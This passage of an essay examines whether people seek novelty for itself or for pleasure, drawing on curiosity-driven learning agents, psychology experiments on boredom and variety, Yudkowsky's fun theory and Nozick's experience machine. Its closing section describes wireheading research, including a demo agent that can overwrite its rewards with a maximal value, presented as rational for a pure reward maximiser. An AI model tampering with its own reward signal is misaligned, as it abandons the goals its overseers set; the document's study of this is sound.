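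The problem arises because prediction errors have different causes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains however much the agent learns. Only epistemic errors show where the agent has something to learn. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent rewarded this way may ignore a screen that switches among a few preset pictures, but stay forever in front of a screen that keeps showing new ones.

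Schmidhuber's formula avoids both traps in principle, since pictures without any learnable pattern never improve the compressor. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a room where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. An agent rewarded for learning soon adopts the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

In practice, learning progress is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in a grid of 900 cells, half of them predictable and the rest random. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, about equal to the lowest error possible on pure noise. An agent rewarded for improvement, using a method that Schmidhuber published in 1991, got its error down to 2.94, but an agent that moved at random did slightly better, at 2.35. The test was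 small, with five runs for each method, and it is better evidence about the early method than about the principle. But an agent that pursues learning progress has to estimate it, and with a poor estimate it can do worse than an agent that has none.

People can also spend a long time exploring randomness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people searched for money in a network of 58 pictures. At each picture they chose one of three disks, which usually took them to another picture. Fifty of the pictures formed a random region, where two of the disks led to a random picture and the third led back out. The participants knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers arranged the network so that each person would almost certainly find only one of them.

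Participants who had found the 2-franc prize searched for just as long in later rounds and kept returning to the random region. An ideal seeker of information would have lost interest in that region. A model of novelty-seeking reproduced their behaviour well. Most participants could afterwards draw much of the route to the prize, so they weren't simply lost. A few people explored the random region even after finding the 4-franc prize, when they had nothing more to gain.

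This counts against learning progress as the only motive for exploring, although the participants were looking for money and nobody asked whether they were having fun. When people explore without being paid for what they find, learning progress and novelty both seem to matter. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. They stayed longer where they were learning faster, and chose where to go next based partly on how much they expected to learn and partly on how new each environment looked.

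### Goals that lose their attraction

Gershman's agent seeks expected prediction error, and it learns about the value of its goals rather than about patterns in what it observes. It chooses its own goals and prefers those whose value it underestimates most. Suppose Ruth could learn a jig or a waltz on the accordion. The jig would be worth 10 to her but she expects 4, and the waltz would be worth 6 but she expects 2. By this rule she would choose the jig, because she underestimates it by 6 and the waltz by 4. The last column of the table combines ordinary value (V) with expected prediction error (U), as a quarter of V plus three quarters of U.

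| Goal | Value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jig, before she knows it | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Jig, once she knows its value | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Waltz, untried | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

On either rule she begins with the jig. Once she knows how good the jig is, it offers no more positive surprises, so she turns to the waltz, even though it is worth less. If she gave ordinary value more than half the weight, she would keep playing the jig. Changing that weight lets the model describe both people who move on and people who settle down.

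It is unclear how Ruth could seek out a goal that she underrates. If she knew that the jig was worth 10, she would raise her estimate and the expected error would disappear. If she were fully consistent, she would also raise her estimates after noticing that new tunes usually turn out better than she expects. The model therefore works only if estimates lag behind what the agent can anticipate by other means. Gershman assumes that they change slowly or not at all while the agent pursues a goal.

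In Gershman's theory, prediction errors can be positive or negative, so an unpleasant surprise counts against a goal. An agent rewarded only for the size of its errors would have as much reason to seek unpleasant surprises as pleasant ones. An agent that sets its own goals could declare everything infinitely rewarding, but Gershman argues that it would then come to expect reward everywhere, so its prediction errors would fall to zero. It could keep the errors large by learning slowly, but it would then get less of what it valued. He suggests that people may differ in how much weight they give to ordinary value, and so in how easily they deceive themselves in this way.

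Gershman uses the model to interpret experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz on how children play. They brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within reach and some so high that a child had to jump. Most children told to get a pencil took one within reach, but those invited to play a game to get one tended to jump for it. Gershman proposes that they jumped because the result is less certain and teaches them more about what they can do. This is plausible, but the children might simply enjoy jumping. He acknowledges that the model is not yet a practical algorithm, and that researchers still have to test whether it can predict which goals people choose.

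Other writers had connected fun with learning less formally. In *A Theory of Fun for Game Design* (2004), the game designer Raph Koster argued that games give players patterns to learn, and that fun is the brain's response to learning them. A game becomes boring when the player has mastered its patterns, or when she can't make out any and it seems like noise, as in Schmidhuber's theory. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied rock climbers, chess players and other people who put great effort into activities that brought them little or no outside reward, and described a state of complete absorption that he called flow. It tends to occur when a task is about as hard as the person can manage, since an easier task bores her and a much harder one makes her anxious. Flow doesn't require learning, because a climber may be absorbed in a route she has climbed many times. To be in flow, she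 must attend to the rock rather than to how much she is enjoying herself.

### Fun in video games

In 2008 Schmidhuber called for experiments on whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest and disappears when the improvement stops. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) came close to testing this. Players learn little from very easy levels of a game, because they can already do them, or from very hard ones, because they make no progress. So if fun comes from learning, levels of intermediate difficulty should be the most fun. Brändle and colleagues looked for this pattern in three games whose players design levels for one another.

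| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty | Measure of enjoyment | Effect of squared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robozzle (puzzles) | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' ratings | Share of votes in favour | −0.04 |
| Trackmania (car racing) | 138,662 | 614,770 | Category chosen by the level's creator | Number of awards | −0.47 |
| Super Mario Maker (running and jumping) | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who failed to finish | Share of players who gave a star | −0.002 |

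A negative number in the last column means the curve of enjoyment against difficulty bends downwards, as the theory predicts. The sizes of these numbers can't be compared between games because the games use different scales. With this much data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. The measures also have weaknesses. Robozzle players may have rated levels as medium difficulty because they enjoyed them, as Brändle and colleagues point out, and a Trackmania level can collect many awards just because many people have played it.

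Super Mario Maker has the best measure of difficulty, based on more than 32 million attempts, but its results fit the theory least well. Among the easier levels, players liked the easiest most. They also preferred levels that were about as hard as the creator's label led them to expect (the effect of the squared mismatch was −0.06). Some earlier theories of fun predicted that people would most enjoy levels that turned out easier than expected.

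Brändle and colleagues then ran two online experiments. Participants in both received three dollars for ten minutes whatever they did, so they had no financial reason to play well or to play at all. In one, 98 people guessed which number a machine would produce next, and after three guesses they could switch machines whenever they liked. The variance of a machine's numbers was 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, so some machines produced nearly the same number every time and others were almost random. People stayed longest with machines of variance 1, and the effect of squared variance was −0.03. They also stayed longer when a machine's variance was close to that of machines they had already played (−0.06 for the squared difference).

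In the other experiment, 44 people opened tiles on grids to find out how many points each tile hid. On smooth grids, neighbouring tiles had similar values, so one tile helped to predict the next. People opened the most tiles on fairly smooth grids, and the effect of squared smoothness was −0.06. They also opened more tiles on grids with higher points, although the points didn't accumulate and earned them nothing. This effect was 0.08, or about 8 per cent more tiles for each unit on the scaled measure of points. The number of tiles people opened therefore depended on success as well as difficulty.

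The simulations that Brändle and colleagues ran alongside the experiments give the learning theory weaker support than the curves suggest. Their simulated guesser, which began by expecting a variance of 10, kept learning longest at variances of 10 and 100, but people preferred 1. On the grids, the simulated learner made lasting progress at smoothness levels of 2 and 4, but people preferred 8, where the simulation soon had almost nothing left to learn. In both tasks, people preferred easier conditions than those in which the simulations kept learning longest, and a liking for success would explain this. The theory can accommodate the guessing result, because a guesser that began by expecting a lower variance would also keep learning longest at a lower variance, but nobody measured what the participants expected at the start.

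Brändle and colleagues did not measure how much any player learned. In support of the learning theory, they cite an earlier experiment in which software adjusted a game's difficulty to suppress players' learning progress. Under those conditions, the balance between difficulty and skill had no detectable effect on enjoyment. This fits the idea that difficulty matters only because of learning, although an experiment can also fail to find an effect for other reasons. Brändle and colleagues also caution that votes measure how much players liked a level afterwards, while the number of guesses or tiles measures how much they wanted to continue. The dopamine experiments with rats and drug users showed that liking and wanting can differ greatly.

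### Predicting fun and aiming at it

Even if better experiments showed that Schmidhuber's formula predicts people's enjoyment very well, it would not follow that players aim at learning progress. The number of calories in food predicts fairly well which foods people find tempting, and natural selection probably explains why. But few people eat cake for the calories, and many would be pleased to have the same cake without them. As with reward in general, a formula may describe what people do, or explain how they came to do it, without identifying their goal.

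Some of the artificial agents do aim at the quantity in the formula. Schmidhuber's ideal learner predicts how much reward for learning each course of action will bring over the rest of its life, then chooses the best. The simpler agent in the room of boxes can follow its policy of opening the next red box without considering reward, as in Turner's account of how training shapes a learner. In Gershman's model, one process selects goals by expected prediction error and another pursues the chosen goal efficiently. A child who worked this way would jump because she wanted the pencil at the top of the wall, even if prediction error explained why she had chosen it as her goal.

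Brändle and colleagues suggest that players may choose medium levels because they enjoy them, without consciously deciding to maximise their learning progress. The sceptic might take this as support for line 1, since a player who stays for the enjoyment could be aiming at pleasure. But enjoyment can also keep her playing while she aims at something else, such as getting the car round the last bend.

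Cases where people learn without enjoying it, or enjoy an activity without learning much, are more informative. Brändle and colleagues mention people who repeatedly solve a Rubik's Cube when they already know how, and students who learn a great deal for an exam but are bored throughout. If these people aimed only at learning progress, the cube solvers would stop and the students would not be bored. A defender can say that the cube solvers are still getting faster and that the students expect to forget what they learn. Crosswords are harder for a defender to explain. Reading the solution would improve a solver's model of the puzzle faster than working it out, yet most solvers don't want to see it. A defender could reply that working it out also trains the solver for future puzzles, which might bring more progress in the long run, but this would not explain why someone doing her last crossword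 would still avoid looking at the answers.

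## Whether novelty is wanted for itself or for its pleasure

According to line 1 of the charge, Ruth aims only at pleasure. She does expect each journey and each instrument to bring a pleasure unlike her earlier ones. But she might want unfamiliar pleasures only because familiar ones fade, or she might want the unfamiliarity itself. Most of her life fits both descriptions, because new things usually please her. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she would choose something new over something familiar that she would enjoy more.

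Even if she picks the new thing in such a case, we need to know how much she expected to enjoy it. If she wrongly thought she would enjoy it more, she was still aiming at pleasure. If she expected to enjoy it less, she wanted something besides the pleasure of the moment, but that need not have been novelty. She might have wanted a story to tell her friends.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wrote the main essays on fun theory, thinks people want novelty for its own sake. He had already rejected line 1 in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told an audience that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but told Stock he would never take one. Stock was surprised, because he expected the pills to be much more fun than doing the science.

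Yudkowsky argues that people can value something both for itself and as a means. A man who takes ibuprofen while writing an essay wants the headache gone because it hurts, and also because he wants to finish the essay. So the sceptic has to show that happiness is the only result people value for itself, not just that it results from most of what they do, or even that it is always the result they care about most. Yudkowsky took this point from a paper by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson.

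He values a real discovery together with someone's joy in it, and he doesn't claim that the discovery would be worth anything if nobody enjoyed it. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room, for example, has no value for him. If Ruth feels the same way about music, she will drop any instrument that never pleases her, as the sceptic says, but she will still want more than the pleasure.

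One reader replied that if Yudkowsky values something that others don't, it must be because valuing it makes him happy. This reader used "happiness" as a conventional name for a person's final reason, whatever that reason is. Line 1 is then true of everyone, but "happiness" no longer means a feeling that a pill could produce.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about games. If players wanted only gold and points, designers could improve every game by making it easier, until the player just stared at a screen that said "YOU WIN". For some goals, only the result matters. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy one from a stranger for thirty dollars. But a runner in a race wants real opponents and to win by her own effort. Crossword solvers who avoid the answers seem like the runner. A hedonist can say that seeing the answers would take away the pleasure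 of solving. These cases therefore show that people want more than results, but not that they want more than pleasure.

### Table legs

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as a computer program and can change what he enjoys. He has made 162,329 table legs in his workshop, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he did original work in group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Software he calls his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals, and he finds each one completely absorbing.

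In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this passage horrifying. He might carve one table leg to learn something, but Peer learns nothing from the last leg that he didn't learn from the others. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. Yet Peer is never bored and doesn't want to be doing anything else. Anyone who believes Peer enjoys himself as much as he seems to, but would still refuse to become like him, cares about something besides pleasure.

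However, people may not believe this. A reader who pictures the workshop will probably keep her own tastes, and so imagine being bored there. Asking her about a Peer who felt twice the pleasure she does would help, but she might still be unable to imagine that pleasure coming from table legs.

Yudkowsky uses Peer to ask whether we could run out of fun. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. Someone solving her first Rubik's Cube can learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. She learns less from a second cube, and only a little more from a bigger one. Cleverer people learn faster, so they should run out sooner, but they also come to understand problems that used to be impossible for them, just as solving the cube makes it easier to invent group theory. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but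 it has fewer kinds of fun.

Suppose the number of problems a mind can represent doubles with every bit added to its size. The number of enjoyable ones may grow much more slowly, perhaps only with the square of the size, and still exceed what anyone could get through before outgrowing that size. Yudkowsky's evidence that new insights never end comes from Turing machines, which are idealised computers. The maximum number of steps a machine can run before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape, is 1, 6, 21 and 107 for machines with one to four states. No single program can compute this maximum for every number of states, so finding the values seems to require an endless series of new ideas. Yudkowsky regards this argument as suggestive rather than conclusive. When he wrote, mathematicians only suspected that the fifth value was 47,176,870, and a group of online collaborators proved it in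 2024.

An endless supply of insights is good only for people who want insights. One commenter could not see why solving another arbitrary mathematical problem was better than making another table leg. Another asked for respect for the human pleasure of doing things that teach us nothing. A third pointed out that Peer hadn't run out of harder projects, since his exoself had picked table legs at random. If so, his next passion might be as difficult as group theory, and his life contains far more variety than most lives do.

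### The argument from boredom

Yudkowsky gives his main argument in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), where he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. He uses "boredom" to mean a preference for a steady supply of certain new things. A video-game level is not new if only the colours of the pixels have changed. It would also be bad to tire of some repeated activities, such as breathing or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. Novelty matters between these extremes, in activities such as games, art and science, where something is new if it contains a lesson that earlier insights don't cover.

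In steps, the argument is this:

1. An ideal optimiser explores only as long as it expects to gain from what it finds.
2. After that, it repeats the best thing it has found.
3. People want a steady supply of novelty even when they can't expect to gain in this way.
4. So they want novelty as an end, and not as a means of finding better things to repeat.

A small calculation shows why step 1 is true. Ruth is in Tbilisi and knows a restaurant where dinner gives her a pleasure of 6. A new restaurant has one chance in four of giving her 10 and three chances in four of giving her 2, which is 4 on average. If it turns out well she can go back every evening, and if not she can return to the old one, so each later evening is worth 10/4 + 3 × 6/4 = 7 on average. With n evenings left, her two options are worth

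try the new restaurant: 4 + 7(n − 1)

stay with the old one: 6n

and trying the new restaurant gains her n − 3. With ten evenings left she should try it. With three left it makes no difference, and on the last evening it costs her 2 on average.

Suppose Ruth knows these odds and still tries the new restaurant on her last evening. She can't be looking for somewhere better to eat tomorrow, but she may enjoy trying something new, which the numbers don't include. If that enjoyment adds 3 to the pleasure of the meal, the new restaurant is worth 7 on average, and she has chosen it for its pleasure after all.

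The argument from boredom has the same gap. It may show that people don't want novelty merely to make better choices later, but they could still want it because repetition feels dull and new things feel good. Yudkowsky compares the desire for novelty to the desire for sex, which persists when people use contraception. The comparison shows that a desire can outlast its evolutionary purpose, but a hedonist will add that many people who use contraception have sex for pleasure.

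Boredom can be unpleasant enough to drive people's choices. Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in *Just Think* (2014), left people alone for fifteen minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had all tried the shock beforehand, so they would have learnt little from another, and they had said they would pay to avoid it. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women still pressed the button at least once. A hedonist can say that, for a moment, the boredom was worse than the shock.

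Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on people wanting novelty even when repetition wouldn't bore them. He imagines aliens who have no inherent preference for novelty and spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game, enjoying it every time. If Ruth would not want to become like them, line 1 is false of her. One commenter, however, saw no reason why people who had met their obligations to others shouldn't turn themselves into "orgasmium", a forum term for matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

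### Whether people really want a steady supply

In the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the essay described human boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

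One commenter replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since the people Hanson had in mind don't eat the same meal every day or see the same film on every visit to the cinema. Another mentioned people who play Mario Kart thousands of times. Someone suggested in response that these players might notice finer details than a beginner would. Someone else objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, we need another word.

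That objection is fair, because if we assume that everyone who happily repeats an activity is finding new details in it, no amount of repetition could count against step 3. A sceptic who explains every choice by a hidden pleasure is equally impossible to refute. The claim is easier to test if it says only that people tire of repetition once they notice nothing new in it. People who go bowling every week for the company may already be a counterexample, unless their conversation counts as something new.

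Another commenter argued that boredom is useful to any efficient searcher, whatever its goals. A program that keeps looking in one place will miss better places, so it needs some tendency to move on. In Yudkowsky's example, the optimiser stops exploring only because it has nothing useful left to find. This is a good reason to expect boredom-like behaviour in many kinds of agent. It doesn't show that people want novelty only as a means, because evolution can produce a response that the person doesn't use as a means to anything. Someone standing on a glass floor she knows is safe may still want to step off it. She isn't working out how to avoid a fall, although people presumably have the fear because it helps them avoid falls.

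A different suggestion was that boredom is a sign that a person's present activity has not recently helped with some of her goals. Ruth may put down the oud after two hours because she hasn't seen her friends all week. An old friend and a familiar café would then satisfy her. This explains why people rotate among familiar activities, which a desire for novelty alone would not, but it doesn't explain why Ruth leaves for a country where she knows nobody.

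### Removing boredom

In *Utopic Nightmares*, another LessWrong writer proposes that a very advanced society could edit boredom out of human nature, or let people control when they feel it. Boredom has helped drive scientific progress, but the writer sees no reason to keep it once further progress adds little to anyone's life. If people then missed unpredictability, they could edit that need out too. When the writer asked, a commenter said he would rather die than be given the exact thrill of discovery directly if there were no truths left to find.

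*Against Against Boredom*, a reply by another forum member, defends boredom with a simple model. An agent estimates V, the number of future states it could reach, and acts to make V as large as possible. Its feelings at each step follow the rule

reward = change in V + c

where c is a constant. When V stops rising, the reward is c. The writer thinks c is negative in people, which is why they suffer when nothing changes. If V is stuck at 100 and c is −2, the agent feels −2 at every step. An engineer could change c to 2, and the agent would feel good for ever, but V would still be 100. The writer therefore objects that removing boredom "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being".

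A hedonist would reject the assumption that V measures well-being. V is an odd measure for anyone to use, since a woman who joins a ship's crew for a year closes off most of her possible futures for that year and may be better off. The model also describes boredom badly. The constant c applies at every step, whether the agent stays or moves, so changing c does not affect the agent's choices. Daswani and Leike noted this of any constant added to every reward. Real boredom makes repetition in particular feel worse, so removing boredom would change what people do.

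The reply's author also compares boredom to simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately makes some bad moves. A climber who only goes uphill will stop on the first small peak, and she must go down to reach a higher one. Boredom might similarly make people leave small peaks. The proposer answered that a society with complete control over its surroundings would know where the highest peaks were. One commenter doubted that anyone can recognise a small peak without walking far from it, and added that the landscape keeps changing. Another thought the edit was unnecessary, because people can avoid boredom by filling the world with interesting things, just as they can avoid pain without losing the ability to feel it.

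Boredom evolved, but that doesn't settle whether people should keep it. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter points out that people like some of their evolved values and would gladly lose others, such as needing an enemy to feel motivated. LessWrong's page on fun theory makes the same distinction. It supports keeping curiosity and suggests that people might drop bloodlust.

Ruth could find out something about her motives by imagining that she had the pill that stops familiar pleasures from fading. If she would take it, cancel her flights and listen to the same record every night, she wanted new things because the old ones had faded. If she would take it and still travel, despite loving the record as much as ever, boredom could not explain why. We would learn less if she refused the pill, since many people dislike the idea of altering their minds.

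Forgetting would also prevent boredom. In Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophical dialogue about immortality, *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), carp with a thirty-second memory swim round a small pool and find it new each time. They can also meet an old acquaintance as if for the first time. August Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, includes forgetting among the ways an immortal might avoid a pernicious kind of boredom. Other ways include finding endless new projects that suit her character, or a project that never stops being interesting. Gorman thinks nobody is well placed to know whether they have the traits these solutions require. But forgetting, as with Ruth's repeated first evening in Lisbon, would add no new experience to a life.

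### Boring lives and interesting experiences

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved all their practical problems. They could then control their moods, so nobody would have to feel bored. But their lives might still be boring in the sense that they contained nothing that deserved much interest. According to *Book Review*, a post about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom treats safe, permanent bliss as the worst case for such people and urges readers not to dismiss it by reflex.

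Peer is not bored, but his life in the workshop might be boring in Bostrom's second sense. Ruth has no reason to object to Peer's solution if she wants only to avoid feeling bored. But if she wants her life to be interesting whether or not she would notice the difference, she wants something other than pleasure.

It is hard to say what makes a life boring in this second sense, because whether an activity is repetitive depends partly on how closely one looks. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different until it can watch its own code run. It then sees the same routine evaluate positions and pick a move every time. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence completely would make everything seem like this. A commenter answered that musicians who have analysed a Bach partita thoroughly don't lose interest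 in it. The game and the music stay the same however closely they are examined, so being able to describe a life as repetitive can't be enough to make it boring. This also makes it harder to prove that Peer's life is boring, since each piece of wood has its own grain.

In *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023), the philosopher Lorraine Besser argues that an experience can be good for someone because it is interesting, and that this value is not a form of pleasure. Whether an experience is interesting depends on how the person's mind engages with what is happening, so the same dinner may interest one guest and not another. If a traveller's bus breaks down in the mountains and a stranger takes her in, her day could be uncomfortable and frightening but still more interesting than a pleasant day at the beach.

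Psychologists have some evidence that people separate interest from pleasantness. In *Must Interesting Things Be Pleasant?* (2006), Samuel Turner and Paul Silvia asked people to rate paintings and found that disturbing ones could be interesting without being pleasant. Interest and pleasantness also depended on different judgements about the paintings.

How much this matters to line 1 depends on the theory of pleasure. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, an interesting day may contain little of it, and a woman who wants such days wants something other than pleasure. On Heathwood's theory, an experience is a pleasure if she wants, for its own sake, to be having it. Her day in the mountains could then count as a pleasure despite the fear. The sceptic could keep line 1 by adopting this theory, but line 2 would be harder to defend, because a pleasure would include the experience itself and not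 just a signal. Besser's claim is also about what is good for people, and Ruth might not want interesting experiences even if they would benefit her.

### Choosing what one enjoys less

Some experiments have tested whether people give up enjoyment for variety. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks to eat in class over three weeks. Of those who had to choose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose one each week. Those who planned ahead seem to have expected to tire of a favourite that they would have been happy to eat again a week later, so the simplest explanation is that they misjudged what they would enjoy.

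In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (1999), Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman had people choose a sequence of popular songs and rate their enjoyment as they listened. People often switched from a favourite to a song they liked less, even though they would still have enjoyed the favourite more. They may have wanted variety for itself, but people also tended to judge varied sequences more favourably in retrospect. They might therefore have been choosing what would be pleasant to remember, or relying on memories that exaggerated how much they had enjoyed variety before. The experiments show that people don't always maximise enjoyment as they listen, but not that anyone knowingly gave up pleasure overall.

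Ratner and Kahn later found that people chose more variety when others would see their choices, which supports Hanson's suggestion about status. Someone who wants to look interesting wants novelty for that purpose, and perhaps also enjoys being admired.

In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), Ed O'Brien tested whether people underrate repetition, in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, everyone first visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. Enjoyment sometimes fell the second time, but by less than people had predicted. The error was larger for complicated things, mostly because people noticed details the second time that they had missed the first. In two further studies, participants gave something up to avoid repeating an experience because they wanted to enjoy themselves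 more, although repeating it would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

These are clear cases of a mistaken forecast, and they support line 1 for these choices, because the participants were trying to maximise enjoyment. They also suggest that Ruth could find more new pleasures than she expects in music she already knows. The studies compared only first and second experiences, so we can't infer from them whether the hundredth would be just as good.

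In *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences* (2011), Anat Keinan and Ran Kivetz found that people chose unusual holidays and foods, such as a night in a freezing ice hotel or bacon ice cream, even though they predicted that the ordinary alternative would be more pleasant. Keinan and Kivetz argue that people treat such experiences as items on a checklist, and so feel that they are using their leisure productively. People who cared more about being productive, or whom the researchers had prompted to think about productivity, were more drawn to these experiences.

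This is better evidence against line 1, because people chose what they expected to enjoy less. A hedonist could say that they expected satisfaction later from having done it, so their total pleasure would still be higher. But the study gives little support to the view that people want novelty for itself, since the participants seem to have wanted an accomplishment. Ruth's forty countries could be a list of this kind. She might ask herself whether she would go to a forty-first if she could never count it or mention it to anyone.

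Curiosity can also lead people towards things they expect to dislike. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left participants with some pens while they waited for what they thought was the experiment. Some pens gave a small electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them than when the pens were labelled. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty even when they expect a bad result. But in another of their experiments, people who first predicted how they would feel were less likely to satisfy their curiosity. Some of the others may not have considered how they would feel, so the evidence points to both a separate desire for information and a failure to forecast.

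In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate define a psychologically rich life as one full of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective, and argue that some people want it in addition to happiness and meaning. In an earlier study, Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose just one of a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life. Between about 7 and 17 per cent in each country chose the rich life. The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans about their greatest regret. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

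A minority chose richness over happiness, which suggests that richness is a separate aim for them, but they were describing an ideal and gave up nothing in practice. Some may also have thought that a "happy life" sounded dull and that they would enjoy a rich one more, which would be another forecast of pleasure. The results also allow for differences between people, so Line 1 could be true of someone who chose happiness and false of someone like Ruth.

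In *A Primate Temporal Cortex–Zona Incerta Pathway for Novelty Seeking* (2022), Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues searched for the brain circuits behind novelty seeking. Monkeys learned that looking at certain familiar objects would give them a chance to see a new one. The new objects brought no food or drink, but the monkeys looked for them anyway. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, became active when a monkey expected a new object, before its eyes moved. When the researchers temporarily shut this region down, the monkeys sought novelty less. Neurons in the lateral habenula and many dopamine neurons, which researchers usually associate with reward seeking, did not regulate this behaviour.

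Monkeys can't report whether they enjoy seeing new objects, so the experiment can't show whether they want novelty itself or the pleasure it brings. But it does count against one of the sceptic's explanations, that new things attract Ruth only because they set off a stronger burst of the ordinary reward signal. If her brain works like theirs, an unfamiliar street could attract her even if she expected no more reward from it than from the street she knows.

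## Which machines each pursuit would accept

According to line 4 of the charge, anyone who aims at frequent, strong reward signals should accept a device that supplies more of them. Whether this is true of a particular person depends on exactly what she is pursuing and what the device does.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could make a person think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is in the tank, she does not know she is there. Other people can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

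Nozick gave three reasons to refuse the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had floated in a tank for years would be neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings could construct. He then imagined machines that would meet some of these complaints. A transformation machine would turn the user into whatever sort of person she wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results she would have produced herself. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live people's lives for them.

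In Nozick's revised version of the machine, in *The Examined Life* (1989), friendly beings from another galaxy provide it, and the user can programme the rest of her life in advance and then forget having entered. If she wants uncertainty, a random device can choose among scenes she selects. Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, each from their own position. He thought this might be less objectionable, but "objectionable nevertheless", because people want their world to be actual as well as shared. He did not rule out short visits, which might teach people something or give them harmless pleasure.

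Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument against hedonism about well-being from two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would be. Nozick did not base the first premise on what people want, since he held that a connection with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. Line 4 is instead about whether the machine would give Ruth what she is after. Given a foolish aim, someone could have every reason to accept a machine that would be bad for her.

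### Three devices

The sceptic could offer Ruth any of these:

- A direct stimulator, which produces pleasure or a reward signal and nothing else.
- A scripted experience machine, which plays scenes that somebody chose beforehand. If Ruth seems to decide to turn left in Lisbon, her deciding is part of the script.
- A simulated world, which runs by its own rules and responds to what she does. Nobody has fixed what she will find there, and she can enter it alone or with other people.

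Nozick thought that a person on his machine would make no choices, and certainly no free ones. Bramble replies that the designers could improve the options she seems to have and let her choose among them. She would then exercise a kind of free will, and the machine would be close to a simulated world.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a formula that shows how a direct stimulator differs from the other two. They distinguish the inner reward ř, which the agent should be getting, from the reward r that it observes:

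r = d(ř)

In ordinary life, the function d leaves rewards unchanged. If a friend's arrival is worth 0.6 to Ruth and a missed train is worth 0.1, she observes rewards of 0.6 and 0.1. A stimulator replaces d with a function that always returns 1. An experience machine keeps the original d but changes the friend and the train.

### The largest sum of pleasure

A hedonist who adds up pleasures, as Bentham did, would accept whichever device gave her the largest total. That is probably the direct stimulator, because even a well-written script has less pleasant stretches. If the scenes gave her an average pleasure of 6 and the stimulator a constant 10, choosing the scenes would give her 40% less pleasure.

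John Aslanides built a simple model of this choice for *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser. An agent moves about a grid collecting rewards, and one tile lets it replace every later reward with the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could get elsewhere on the grid. Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wishes to maximise rewards.

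Before accepting, this hedonist would have to check that the device produced pleasure and not just an urge for more current. She would also need someone to feed her, since animals with electrodes in their reward circuits may neglect food and sleep, and an early death would reduce her total pleasure.

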